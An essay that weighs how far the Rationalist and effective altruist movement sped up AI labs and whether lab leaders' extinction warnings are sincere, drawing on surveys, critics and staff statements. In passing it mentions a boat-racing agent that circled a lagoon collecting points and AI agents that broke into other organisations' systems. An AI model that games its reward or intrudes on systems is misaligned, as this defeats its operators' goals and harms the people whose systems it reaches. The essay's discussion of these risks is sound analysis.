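AI safety researchers and their critics both keep to their own fields. Roytburg and Miller analysed 6,442 conference papers on AI safety or on AI ethics, a field more concerned with present harms such as discrimination. They found that 83% of collaborations stayed within one field, and that ethics researchers were only slightly more open than safety researchers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, used a language model to score another 3,555 papers from the two fields, and it rated about 95% as not seriously engaging with the other side. Some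 of the insularity that critics blame on the movement probably comes from ordinary academic specialisation.

Ahmed and colleagues' own study came out in a special issue on AI and power for papers that had struggled to find a publisher. One of the issue's editors told Hendrix (2024, *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*) that the contributors had reviewed one another's work. People criticise LessWrong for this kind of friendly review, though it does not make the contributors' findings wrong. The study is also better evidence of how people and ideas reached the labs than of what the labs then did with them.

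### Labs without these ties

If the movement's influence mattered, labs founded without it should behave differently. Meta opened its AI laboratory in 2013 under Yann LeCun, a New York University professor who dismisses the idea that AI will wipe people out. Former DeepMind and Meta researchers founded Mistral in Paris in 2023. Both labs became known for publishing their models' weights, the learned numbers people need to run or alter a model. Once the weights are public, a company cannot withdraw the model or stop people from removing its safeguards. Ahmed remarked on Overthink that OpenAI had come to look relatively safe compared with companies such as Mistral.

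Meta gave its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers in February 2023, partly to prevent misuse, but someone leaked the weights. At a government summit in Seoul in May 2024, Meta and Mistral both promised to publish safety frameworks much like responsible scaling policies. Anthropic and OpenAI had adopted such rules months earlier, but Google DeepMind published its own only days before the summit. Ties to the Rationalist community may have affected when some labs took up these practices more than whether they did. Meta and Mistral also had a business reason to release models openly, since a company that trails the leaders can attract developers by giving its models away.

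The discovery that larger models perform better has probably done more than any Rationalist habit to shape how all these companies work. GPT-2 was essentially its predecessor with more than ten times the parameters and data. In 2020 Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish, Dario Amodei and others at OpenAI measured the effect of size. With enough data and training, they found:

prediction error ∝ N^(−0.076)

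N is the number of parameters. Making a model ten times larger multiplies its error by 10^(−0.076), or about 0.84, which is a 16% reduction. A lab that can predict its next improvement this well has a strong reason to raise money for a bigger computer, and it can base its forecasts on a measured trend without relying on LessWrong. Amodei had known Rationalists for years, but this result came from experiments on neural networks.

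The growing size of AI models also moved research out of universities, where academics had invented neural networks and most of the methods for training them. Transformer notes that less than a decade ago a few graphics chips were enough to train a language model. By 2025 the most advanced models required more than 100,000. Anyone who wanted to study them had good reason to join a company, whatever they thought about extinction risk. The company then had to earn back the cost. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, remembers being able to do research with no commercial use but doubts it would be as easy now. Another former OpenAI researcher said staff needed much less evidence to make claims about how good AI would be than to discuss its dangers.

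## Would the labs exist without the movement?

Rationalists and effective altruists helped start all three companies, but other people might have started something similar without them. Chips would have kept getting cheaper anyway, and Google was already spending heavily on neural networks before OpenAI existed.

The best-known claim that the movement helped create the labs comes from inside the movement. Oliver Habryka and Ben Pace work at Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind LessWrong. In August 2021, Lightcone opened an office in Berkeley for people working on existential risk. Habryka and Pace announced in January 2023 that it would close, and they later published their reasons in *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*. Habryka wrote that the movement had played "a pretty substantial role" in founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and he felt it had done a lot to bring AGI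 closer. He thought he would prefer a world without the three labs, though he was quite uncertain.

Habryka had also noticed that people who feared AGI were responsible for a large share of the progress towards it. He suspected that thinking about AGI all day makes people better at building it. He thought a less likely explanation was that the movement attracts clever people who are open to strange ideas. Such people might have done just as well in AI without hearing of Yudkowsky, so their share of the work is a poor measure of how much the movement sped up that progress.

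Altman made a similar claim on 3 February 2023, much more cheerfully. In a tweet reproduced by the newsletter Smoking Robot, he wrote that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He credited Yudkowsky with getting many people interested in AGI, helping DeepMind raise money when the subject was not considered respectable, and being "critical in the decision to start openai". He added that Yudkowsky might someday deserve the Nobel Peace Prize. *Open AI Dangerous Technology* (2023) suggests that Altman may have been trolling, since Yudkowsky had recently said on a podcast that he cried alone at night after OpenAI's creation. Altman knows why he co-founded OpenAI, so his remark about that decision deserves more weight than the one about DeepMind. But he gave Google as the reason when he proposed the project to Musk in 2015.

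Ben Landau-Taylor, a writer who has known the Rationalists for years, argues in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (2025) that the people who feared superintelligence convinced talented entrepreneurs that it was possible and enormously powerful, and the entrepreneurs then set out to build it. Musk and Sutskever, for example, signed an open letter on AI safety at a 2015 conference and co-founded OpenAI months later. That same year, effective altruists began inviting the labs' leaders to speak and recruit at their conferences. Prominent members of the movement didn't start criticising the labs in public until 2022.

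The movement's leaders had good reason to expect that some of the people they alarmed would try to build AGI. Landau-Taylor says he foresaw this and in 2013 asked two leading Rationalists, one of them the head of MIRI, why raising awareness would help if it might inspire people to speed up the research. By his account, both knew the objection and thought it entirely plausible, but neither argued that the benefits would be greater. This is his own memory of two conversations, but Legg had already told Yudkowsky in 2008 that he meant to build AGI and make it as safe as he could.

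### DeepMind's early money

The case that the movement had a decisive influence is strongest for DeepMind, whose founders reached Peter Thiel through Yudkowsky. The LessWrong discussion *openai deepmind anthropic etc should shut down* includes the argument that the labs pursued AGI when the subject was taboo and there was little money in it. On this view, believers started labs that the market would not have created.

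That describes 2010 well, but it was out of date within three years. In 2012 Sutskever and two colleagues in Toronto won the leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin with a neural network, and Google bought their start-up in 2013. Hassabis could then have raised money for neural networks much more easily, perhaps by promising something less ambitious than AGI. He had already founded one company and would probably have tried to start another.

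Without the movement, DeepMind might have started a few years late, or Hassabis and Legg might have gone to work for Google. They would have lost the early years in which Thiel, Tallinn and a few others funded their pursuit of AGI without a product to sell. Even a short delay could have had large effects, because OpenAI's founders were reacting to DeepMind, and Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI.

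The movement was also not the only source of Legg's interest in superintelligence. He had learned about the idea from Ray Kurzweil as well as from Yudkowsky, and Kurzweil's books sold well independently of LessWrong.

### Musk's money

Musk would have been hard to replace as a donor. In 2015 hardly anyone expected an AGI lab to make a profit, and OpenAI was a nonprofit, so ordinary investors had no reason to fund it.

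Musk's reason for giving was partly Rationalist, since he had read Bostrom's argument that superintelligence would be decisive. But he had also talked to Hassabis, who believed the same thing. Musk might therefore have wanted a rival to DeepMind even if Bostrom had never written his book, though he would have been much less likely to want a new lab if DeepMind had not existed.

The researchers would have been easier to replace than the money, or at least they would have kept working. Sutskever was at Google before he joined OpenAI and could have stayed there. Leaving gave him an employer willing to risk nearly everything on a few large experiments.

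### Who would have scaled language models?

The most detailed evidence that the movement sped up AI concerns the years after the labs were founded. *What just happened?*, a 2026 essay by a researcher who joined DeepMind in 2018 and OpenAI in 2021, describes how people who wanted to make AI safe pushed both companies towards large language models.

Sutskever and Alec Radford were mainly responsible for OpenAI's GPT-1. Dario Amodei then led the push for the much larger GPT-2 and GPT-3, partly on the grounds that safety researchers needed a model that could hold a real conversation about human values. Paul Christiano apparently opposed this inside the company, while Geoffrey Irving, another safety researcher, supported it. For GPT-3, Amodei wanted to use all 10,000 chips in a supercomputer Microsoft was about to deliver. According to a passage from Hao's book quoted in henryaj's *Maybe it was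 worse to be right about AI*, many colleagues doubted that the idea would work, and some wanted to expand more gradually.

Safety researchers also made the models useful. OpenAI's testers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. In 2021 John Schulman led work on WebGPT, a model that could look things up online, and argued that this ability would make models more honest. Several safety-minded colleagues joined him. A member of the team later described ChatGPT as WebGPT without the web access.

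Christiano has argued that ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had trained it simply to imitate good conversations. *What just happened?* disputes this, citing the testers' preference for the smaller model. The result shows that human feedback was very effective but can't show how long a company without safety researchers would have taken to make a chatbot that people liked.

At DeepMind, Hassabis doubted that a system could learn enough from language alone, without experience of the world. Irving moved there from OpenAI and argued that text already contained what people had learned from the world. In 2020 he and his colleague Jack Rae started Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model. Irving then led work on Sparrow, a chatbot trained with human feedback. Hassabis later said he had expected the method to fail because it "seemed too easy".

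People at each lab could tell themselves that if they held back, someone else would go ahead. *What just happened?* points out that the someone else was usually another safety researcher making the same excuse. This seriously weakens that defence. Any one of them may have been replaceable, but the movement as a whole was much less so if most of the replacements came from within it.

But other companies were scaling up too. Google researchers invented the transformer, the kind of neural network used in all these language models, in 2017. Earlier that year, Noam Shazeer and his colleagues at Google had built language models with up to 137 billion parameters, though each model used only a small part of them at a time. In December 2017, Baidu researchers reported that error falls predictably as training data grows, more than two years before OpenAI's paper on scaling. By early 2020, Google and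 Microsoft had trained models with 11 billion and 17 billion parameters, several times the size of GPT-2.

henryaj, an effective altruist, doubts that anyone else was spending millions of dollars on training language models or wanted to, but admits that nobody knows what would have happened otherwise. The work at Google and Microsoft suggests that he underestimates the competition. But GPT-2 may have prompted some of it, and GPT-3 was still ten times the size of Microsoft's model. Google also built a chatbot, Meena, in 2020 and kept it from the public, which Shazeer found so frustrating that he left to start his own company. Google had the technology, but without OpenAI it might have waited years to release it.

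### How much sooner?

LessWrong readers have made widely differing guesses about how much the movement sped up AI, none of which can be tested. One guessed that without Yudkowsky and Bostrom, AI in 2025 would have been perhaps six months to a year behind. Another put the speed-up at about five years, and a third had thought people meant 10 to 40 years.

Part of the disagreement is about how easily latecomers could catch up. Video games and other industries would have paid for better chips anyway, so a company that started later could have trained larger models from the beginning. Suppose the labs start in 2018 and take eight years to reach some milestone, in 2026. Without them, other companies start in 2023 but need only four years because their chips are better, so they reach it in 2027. In this example, the labs' five-year head start brings the milestone forward by only one year.

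The late starters in this example would also have had half as long to study their systems before reaching the milestone, and probably fewer people worrying about what could go wrong. Some Rationalists therefore think the movement brought the milestone a little closer but greatly increased attention to safety. Meta's and Mistral's records give this some support, since both were slower to adopt safety rules. But both were competing with labs that already had such rules, so they are an imperfect guide to what would have happened if nobody had thought of the rules.

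Safety researchers have used similar reasoning to justify going faster. They argued that it is better to make progress now, because if unused chips pile up, someone could later make a sudden and dangerous leap. *What just happened?* objects that people used this argument to justify speeding up whatever they worked on, including algorithms, investment and public interest, until almost nothing remained to slow AI down later. Altman also made the argument, then sought huge sums to build more chip factories, which would have created the surplus he had warned about.

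### Admirers and penitents

The economist Tyler Cowen quoted Habryka's message in a 2023 Marginal Revolution post, *EA, AI, and the rationality community*. He called the movement's influence "truly remarkable" and thought it deserved respect even from people who disagreed with its ideas. He also called the "Doomsters" the greatest accelerationists of all, and said that nobody could separate an interest in funding AI safety from progress in AI. Cowen welcomes the faster progress that Habryka fears, but he agrees with Habryka about what happened. His agreement does little to confirm Habryka's account, because he was relying on it.

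Pace regretted where the movement's money and talent had gone. He listed FTX, OpenAI and Anthropic among the projects that had received its resources without sharing its principles, while MIRI, CFAR and the Future of Humanity Institute had closed or lost support. Habryka said he could judge the character of Anthropic's leaders only slightly better than that of FTX's. He was writing soon after FTX collapsed and admitted that some of his gloom came from watching his social circle become more professional and less like the one he had joined.

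In *What just happened?*, the writer describes finding an old LessWrong post about the community's failure to criticise AI companies, and being "viscerally horrified" at having voted strongly against it, probably for fear of alienating OpenAI. The essay argues that people who keep producing the opposite of what they intend should not have great power, and that their friends should have told them so. It does not claim to know that speeding up AI was bad for the world.

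People who feel guilty about AI can exaggerate their influence as easily as people who want credit for it, because both have to believe that their own choices mattered. Not everyone in the movement is sorry. One LessWrong reader would not trade the site's whole history, including its explanation of the alignment problem, for five more years before AGI.

### The TESCREAL thesis

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, think an ideology much broader than Rationalism drives the race to build AGI. In 2023 they named it TESCREAL, after transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, modern cosmism (which hopes to spread intelligence through space), Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They published their full argument in the journal *First Monday* in 2024. They trace all seven to twentieth-century eugenics, the attempt to improve humanity by controlling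 who has children. In their view, people who promise an AI utopia and people who warn of an AI apocalypse belong to one movement, and both use the distant future to excuse building unsafe systems and ignoring harm to people now.

Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse* (2024) makes a related charge, calling some of those who warn of extinction the industry's biggest champions. The history of the labs partly supports this. Legg, Altman and Musk all feared superintelligence and decided they should help build it. Gebru and Torres are also right that the seven groups share members, since Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Hanson were all on the Extropians' mailing list.

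*Whose Safety?* builds on their thesis with a study of 69,290 conference papers from 2020 to 2025. Of 2,182 papers on AI safety, only eight mentioned race, and none made it a central subject. About 11% of safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of papers on AI ethics. This is good evidence of what safety researchers leave out, but the gap is partly a product of the method, because each paper could belong to only one field and the definitions put research on discrimination under ethics. Neglect of race also doesn't show that the field inherited that neglect from eugenicists.

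Critics object mainly to the way the thesis bundles ideologies together. Ozy Brennan, writing in *Asterisk*, a magazine close to effective altruism, accuses Gebru and Torres of treating different philosophies as one and taking thought experiments out of context. Eli Sennesh and James Hughes call the thesis a left-wing conspiracy theory that combines beliefs nobody could hold at once. Habryka joked that he had never met a cosmist but was apparently great friends with them. The philosopher Seth Lazar thinks the thesis is highly polemical and ignores other strands in the history of AI, to which Torres replied that what counts as polemical is in the eye of the beholder.

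The ideology Gebru and Torres describe cannot by itself explain why anyone built a lab, because people who share it draw opposite conclusions. Yudkowsky wants governments to stop AGI research, while the investor Marc Andreessen, whom some critics place in the same ideological group, thinks slowing AI down will cause deaths. Gebru and Torres could reply that both men consider AGI the most important thing in the world, and that this belief attracts money and talent whichever side a person is on. That is essentially Landau-Taylor's argument, which does not depend on their claims about eugenics.

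Lazar's point about other strands is a bigger difficulty. In 1955 Marvin Minsky and three colleagues proposed a summer of research into machines that could use language, solve problems only people could then solve, and improve themselves. Minsky later became a prominent member of the Extropians' list, but he had wanted to build such machines for more than thirty years before the list existed.

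## Do lab leaders believe their warnings, or are the warnings marketing?

Rationalists can only have helped start the labs by alarming their founders if the founders were really alarmed, which many people doubt. In May 2023 Altman, Amodei, Hassabis and Legg signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which lists the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. All four continued to build AI after signing it. In September 2026 Amodei warned that, without more work on safeguards, large groups of AI agents might be able to seize control of the internet within six to twelve months (Veiga, 2026, *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*).

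A leader who gives such a warning may believe it and have learned it from the Rationalists, or he may have got the idea elsewhere, perhaps from fiction or his own experiments. He may believe it while his interests influence which dangers he stresses and which remedies he proposes. Or he may not believe it, and use it as branding to make his products sound powerful or his company responsible.

Marketing is the easiest of these explanations to test, because someone who is only pretending to be worried has little reason to do so before he has anything to sell, or in private with colleagues.

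### The case that fear sells

In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour calls the warnings "criti-hype", a term Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech coined for criticism that both relies on hype and adds to it. A machine that could kill everyone sounds like it deserves a huge share of society's money. Talk of extinction also draws attention away from the damage AI is already doing. And it gives the labs a reason to continue, because if conscientious people don't build the technology, worse people will. OpenAI's founders reasoned much like this in private.

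Seymour also thinks the danger is imaginary. In his view, a language model has goals only in the sense that a thermostat does, and people who fear AI mistake a regular pattern in its output for a purpose that could produce new purposes. But Amodei's boat-racing program had no inner life either, and it still circled its lagoon collecting points, so a harmful pattern of behavior may be enough to make AI dangerous. Although he thinks the warnings are wrong, Seymour writes that he doesn't doubt the good faith of Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic that September with a warning about extinction, or of Evan Hubinger, who stayed there and supported him.

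Michael Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) that a warning can be both an alarm and an advertisement. He points out that OpenAI and Anthropic were both considering enormous stock market flotations. To justify such valuations, companies need to be selling the most powerful technology in history, and buyers may assume that an AI able to end civilisation can also handle everyday tasks such as email.

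He adds that the warnings are part of the sales pitch "intentional or not". This makes his argument easier to defend, but it limits the argument to the warnings' effect and leaves open whether the speakers mean them. A sincere warning can still help sales, just as a geologist who truthfully reports a large oil field can raise her company's share price.

Serazio's own research suggests that extinction is not an obvious selling point. He studied more than seventy recent television commercials for AI and found themes such as efficiency and empowering entrepreneurs. The commercials offer help with organising a book club, writing a child's fan letter or composing a eulogy. If companies thought fear attracted ordinary customers, their advertising would probably use it. Investors, though, may care less about everyday uses than about how powerful the technology will become.

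David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the legislation that Amodei outlined in November 2026 "regulatory capture", according to Axios. The term means that an industry gets the government to write rules in its own favor. A large lab can afford lawyers and months of safety tests more easily than a start-up can. If AI is dangerous, the government may also decide to trust only a few big companies with it.

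Amodei's proposals were for frontier labs, which build the most advanced models, and would let the government block training it considered too risky. The burden would therefore fall first on Anthropic and its closest competitors, but slowing every lab at once also protects whichever is ahead. Sacks could be right about the plan's effects even if he is wrong about Amodei's motive. Amodei was also asking for help from a government that seemed unlikely to give it. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) quotes Trump rejecting calls for a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI, wins".

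Other critics think the warnings serve to prevent regulation. Truthdig's *Discipline and Punish* (2026) argues that the industry uses the threat of apocalypse to misdirect both its opponents and would-be regulators. This charge and Sacks's could both be true, since a company might want rules about distant catastrophes in place of rules about copyright or jobs. But showing that the labs seek strict rules takes different evidence from showing that they avoid rules, and a sceptic who accepts whichever charge fits the latest news holds a view that no evidence could disprove.

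### Do people with nothing to sell agree?

Scott Alexander, whose essay against making AI open had reached OpenAI's founders, responded in October 2026 to people who call the warnings marketing. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) argues that experts outside the companies are just as worried, that the leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that the supposed plots would be "incredibly dumb".

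Alexander's broadest evidence on outside experts is a survey led by Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. The 2024 round drew responses from 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences. Most were academics with no company affiliation. Alexander reports that more than half put at least a 10% chance on AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and 72% thought safety research should have a higher priority.

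In the 2023 survey round, which had 2,778 participants, Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and their co-authors found that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on the question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that one version of the question drew 1,321 answers, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. At least half of those researchers therefore answered 5% or less, and a minority with higher estimates raised the mean. Of the researchers who expected more bad than good, 59% still put at least a 5% chance on an extremely good result.

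Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised the 2023 survey for its links to effective altruism and for asking people to put a number on extinction at all. The second complaint has some force, since someone who has never thought about the subject may write 5% only because 0% sounds arrogant. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace defends the survey's methods and blames some of the doubts on how briefly her team described the 2022 round.

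The average also depends on who chooses to answer. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, attendees gave an average of 50.5% on a similar question, about three times the researchers' figure. Grace's team recruited through general AI conferences, which should produce a much less one-sided group, though researchers who worry about extinction may still be more willing to respond.

Even with a large discount for these problems, many academics with no AI company to promote take the danger seriously. Their answers undermine the suspicion that people only talk this way when they have something to sell, though they don't show what Altman or Amodei thinks. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop frontier development.

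Alexander also cites the three scientists who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks. Geoffrey Hinton put the chance that AI would destroy humanity at between 10% and 50%, and Yoshua Bengio began campaigning about the danger. The third, Yann LeCun, says he isn't worried, and he runs an AI company valued at $3 billion. Alexander says that neither Hinton nor Bengio was affiliated with a major AI company. That isn't quite right for Hinton, who worked at Google until 2023, but he resigned before giving his warnings, so he probably wasn't trying to promote the company.

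Some of the other people Alexander cites are independent of the companies but not of the Rationalists. Paul Christiano, who left OpenAI in 2021 and later spoke of a 50% chance of "doom" soon after AI reaches human level, had been writing for LessWrong readers for years. His record is good evidence that the warnings are not marketing, but it is much weaker evidence than Hinton's or Bengio's that outsiders reached the same conclusion on their own.

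Outsiders may not be "just as concerned" about every risk the labs describe. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers at labs and universities, 20 of whom named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks. But the academics were more sceptical than the lab researchers that it would lead to explosive growth. People at the labs may know more about what their systems can do, or they may have talked one another into expecting such growth, and in either case they could be sincere.

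### Warnings that came before the companies

Alexander's evidence about early warnings mostly concerns Amodei, who was already debating the danger with Yudkowsky in 2013. The other leaders have also given warnings. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, includes the first Altman quotation below, and Capital Brief's *AI leaders can’t sell doom and expect applause* includes the second.

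| Date | Leader | Warning | Position at the time | Audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2008 | Shane Legg | Accepts Yudkowsky's fear of superintelligence and wants the first powerful AGI to be as safe as possible | Academic researcher, two years before DeepMind | Readers of a blog |
| 2011 | Shane Legg | AI is his "number 1 risk for this century" | Running a year-old DeepMind | LessWrong |
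| August 2014 | Elon Musk | AI could be more dangerous than nuclear weapons | Running Tesla and SpaceX, over a year before OpenAI | Twitter |
| February 2015 | Sam Altman | Superintelligence is "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" | Running Y Combinator, ten months before OpenAI | His blog |
| 2015 | Sam Altman | AI will probably "lead to the end of the world", but there will be great companies first | Running Y Combinator | A conference |
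| January 2016 | Demis Hassabis | Publishing AI research won't make it safe and may increase the danger | Running DeepMind, by then part of Google | Private message to Musk |

When Legg warned about AI in 2008 and Musk in 2014, neither had an AI lab to advertise. Altman's blog post is slightly weaker evidence of sincerity, because he proposed a lab to Musk only three months later and may already have had one in mind. Hassabis's message is weaker still, because he was running the leading lab when he urged a new rival to be careful about publishing, and that advice suited DeepMind. But the message was private, so he could not have expected it to impress customers.

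Bayes' theorem gives a way to work out how far an early warning should move someone who suspects branding. All the numbers here are invented. Suppose the doubter puts a 20% chance on a leader being sincere, which is odds of 1 to 4. A sincere leader has a 60% chance of having warned people before he had an AI company. A pretender has only a 10% chance, since he would have had to raise the subject for some other reason, such as wanting to sound deep. Then:

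odds of sincerity = 1/4 × 0.6/0.1 = 6/4, or a probability of 60%

The doubter should therefore conclude that the leader was probably sincere, but without much confidence. If the leader was already planning a company, a pretender would have been more likely to start warning people early. Raising the chance of a pretender doing so from 10% to 30% lowers the probability that the leader was sincere to 33%, and the doubter should remain a doubter. Further warnings from the same person add little evidence, because people tend to repeat themselves whether or not they mean it. The calculation also covers only what the leader believed when he spoke, and someone who was frightened in 2015 may have stopped being frightened but continued to give the same warnings.

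In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Philip Ball argues that Silicon Valley cultivated a myth of super-smart men whose inventions nobody else could understand, and did it so well that the men now seem to believe it. On this account, the marketing came first and the belief followed. That may describe some people who joined the industry recently, but it doesn't fit Legg, or the people on Yudkowsky's mailing lists, who were discussing dangerous superintelligence before there was an industry to impose the story on anyone.

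### What the staff say

On 8 September 2026 Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced his resignation on X and accused both companies of acting irresponsibly and "gambling with our lives". One of his posts had more than 24 million views when Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduced it two days later. In it he says that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that "This is not a marketing stunt". He adds that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press to sound sensible, but that he hears the same people express fear.

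By Coxon's account, many lab leaders sound more frightened among colleagues than in public, which is the opposite of what we would expect if their warnings were marketing.

Alexander estimates that Coxon probably gave up shares worth millions of dollars by leaving, so he had little to gain from making Anthropic sound impressive. But he did not name the executives, and a researcher who is about to resign over a danger may pay most attention to colleagues who share his fear. Ball complains that journalists treated a junior employee as an authority because he had helped make the technology. That is a fair complaint about Coxon's forecast, but an employee is the right person to ask about what people inside the companies say to one another.

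Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. He also said that his company does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, according to *Who Can Say No?* (2026). Maxwell (2026) notes in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* that Hubinger considered the current risks low.

Seymour asks why a company would let a senior employee say this, and suspects that Anthropic approved it. Perhaps it did, but saying "we have no plan" is a poor way to persuade customers to trust the company with safety. Hubinger's background is a better reason to treat the statement with caution. It is good evidence that some Anthropic staff sincerely fear AI, but Hubinger came from MIRI and may well have feared AI before he joined.

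Soon afterwards, Neel Nanda, a research scientist at DeepMind, also put the risk of extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high" (The Jerusalem Post, *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*). Christiano said he now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*).

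In July, a larger group of employees had already signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement with 1,171 signatures from staff at frontier AI companies. It warns of a real risk that AI progress could speed up beyond people's ability to understand or control the results. The signatories, who include Jared Kaplan of Anthropic and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked the US government to support international work on ways to deliberately slow automated AI development. It would be hard to get so many people at competing companies to join a publicity stunt without anyone exposing it. Still, they asked only for the means to slow down, which people can want without expecting extinction.

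In November, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others thought training should stop. Axios also reported that both companies had models far more powerful than anything they sold, which Serazio would expect investors to welcome. But the same facts can also frighten employees, so their appeal to investors doesn't show that the warnings are insincere.

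In an amended securities filing that month, Anthropic similarly told investors it had met the threshold in its safety policy for AI that speeds up AI research. It based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had seen in current ones. The filing is weak evidence of what Anthropic's leaders fear, because lawyers like to disclose every risk they can think of to protect the company, and because faster research, though dangerous to the public, attracts shareholders. It still deserves more trust than an interview, since a company can be sued for misleading investors.

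David Krueger, a Montreal professor and one of the interviewers in Field and colleagues' study, told Canadian MPs that it was "demonstrably false" to call the concerns a corporate publicity stunt, since they go back decades. According to the openparliament.ca record, he acknowledged that chief executives might sometimes exaggerate to promote their products. But he thought they were mainly desperate, because they were a few years from building something that scared them and wanted somebody to intervene and defuse the race.

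### Would it be a good sales pitch?

Alexander's claim that the plots would be dumb is partly a claim about the public, which opinion polls can test. In the five national polls from 2026 that Hendrix compares, 55% to 77% of American adults said AI was moving too fast or should slow down. An Associated Press poll that October put the figure at 64%, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that eight in ten respondents wanted the government to prioritize protecting workers and keeping AI under human control. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans wanted to slow AI's development but not stop it.

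These numbers are awkward for an industry that wants permission to build faster. Brian Merchant, a critic of the technology companies, doesn't believe that AI will exterminate anyone, but in *The politics and possibilities of 'AI could kill us all'* (2026) he thinks the idea may strengthen the movement against those companies. Capital Brief makes the same point from the companies' side, observing that AI founders seem baffled when the public believes their warnings.

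The polls can't show how much of this mood the leaders caused. AI agents belonging to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had broken into other organisations' systems in the months before, and many people worry more about losing their jobs than about extinction.

Fear doesn't seem to stop people from using AI, either. In an October 2025 YouGov survey of 1,770 American adults, 53% said AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). In the same survey, 85% of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. So a company could warn people about extinction without losing many customers. But the survey doesn't show that the warnings win customers. Testing that would require comparing sales to people who had heard a warning with sales to similar people who had not.

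If warning about extinction were a good way to sell AI, more of the industry would do it. Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta has spent heavily on AI, was asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical. "More hysterical," he replied. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, told *Wired* in June 2023 that he was not at all worried about AGI showing up. Both companies attracted plenty of investors while their leaders played down the danger. This is evidence that fear is not a good sales technique in general, but it is weaker evidence about any one company, since a smaller lab might still want to stand out by sounding more careful than its rivals.

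The warnings have probably been most useful in hiring. Effective altruists were encouraging people worried about AI to work at the labs, and those people were more likely to want to work for a leader who shared the worry. But these recruits would quickly notice if their boss were only pretending, and some of them, like Coxon, have been willing to leave and complain publicly.

### One leader at a time

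Legg's warnings are the hardest to explain as marketing. He accepted that AI was dangerous before he had a company, and he repeated the warning to LessWrong readers in 2011, when investors were already hard to find. He put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity if people built it badly at between 5% and 50%, an estimate that a founder looking for money would not normally volunteer.

The marketing charge fits Hassabis less well, because he has rarely used extinction to draw attention to his work. He expressed his early concern mainly in private, in the message to Musk and in the talks over DeepMind's sale. At the World Economic Forum in 2026, he and Amodei both said they would prefer slower development but doubted that countries could agree on it, according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026). This position was convenient for Hassabis, whose company was competing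 hard, because it committed him to nothing. That is a reason to ask whether self-interest has skewed his views, but it doesn't show that he is insincere.

Musk was warning people about AI before he had a lab, and he sounded at least as anxious in private emails to OpenAI's other founders as he did in his tweets. He has since called AI "a fundamental risk to the existence of human civilization". In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for an immediate moratorium on training more powerful models, and that July he announced his own AI company, xAI. A moratorium would have given a newcomer time to catch up, so self-interest may have influenced his support for one, but it can't explain his fear in 2014.

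Amodei's fear is also old, and so is his main proposal, that labs should coordinate. In 2017, when he worked at OpenAI and had no company of his own, he told the 80,000 Hours podcast that he hoped labs could learn to cooperate on safety as more of them joined the field. Alexander adds that Amodei hired Page Hedley, the adviser who proposed an international body to prevent an AI arms race. This makes it hard to believe that Amodei invented the case for coordination in 2026 to protect Anthropic's lead.

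But Alexander goes too far in saying that the leaders used to give "the exact same warnings". In 2017 Amodei called catastrophe a tail risk and thought the way to make AGI safe would probably become clear in time. He later put a 10% to 25% chance on something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". By September 2026 he was talking about months. An honest observer might well grow more alarmed as AI improved. But Anthropic also grew over those years, which made rules that suited it more valuable, so we can't rule out that his interests influenced his estimates. Still, he hasn't always sounded more alarmed when that might have benefited Anthropic. In October 2024, when the company needed a great deal of capital, he published *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 14,000-word essay about how good a future with AI could be.

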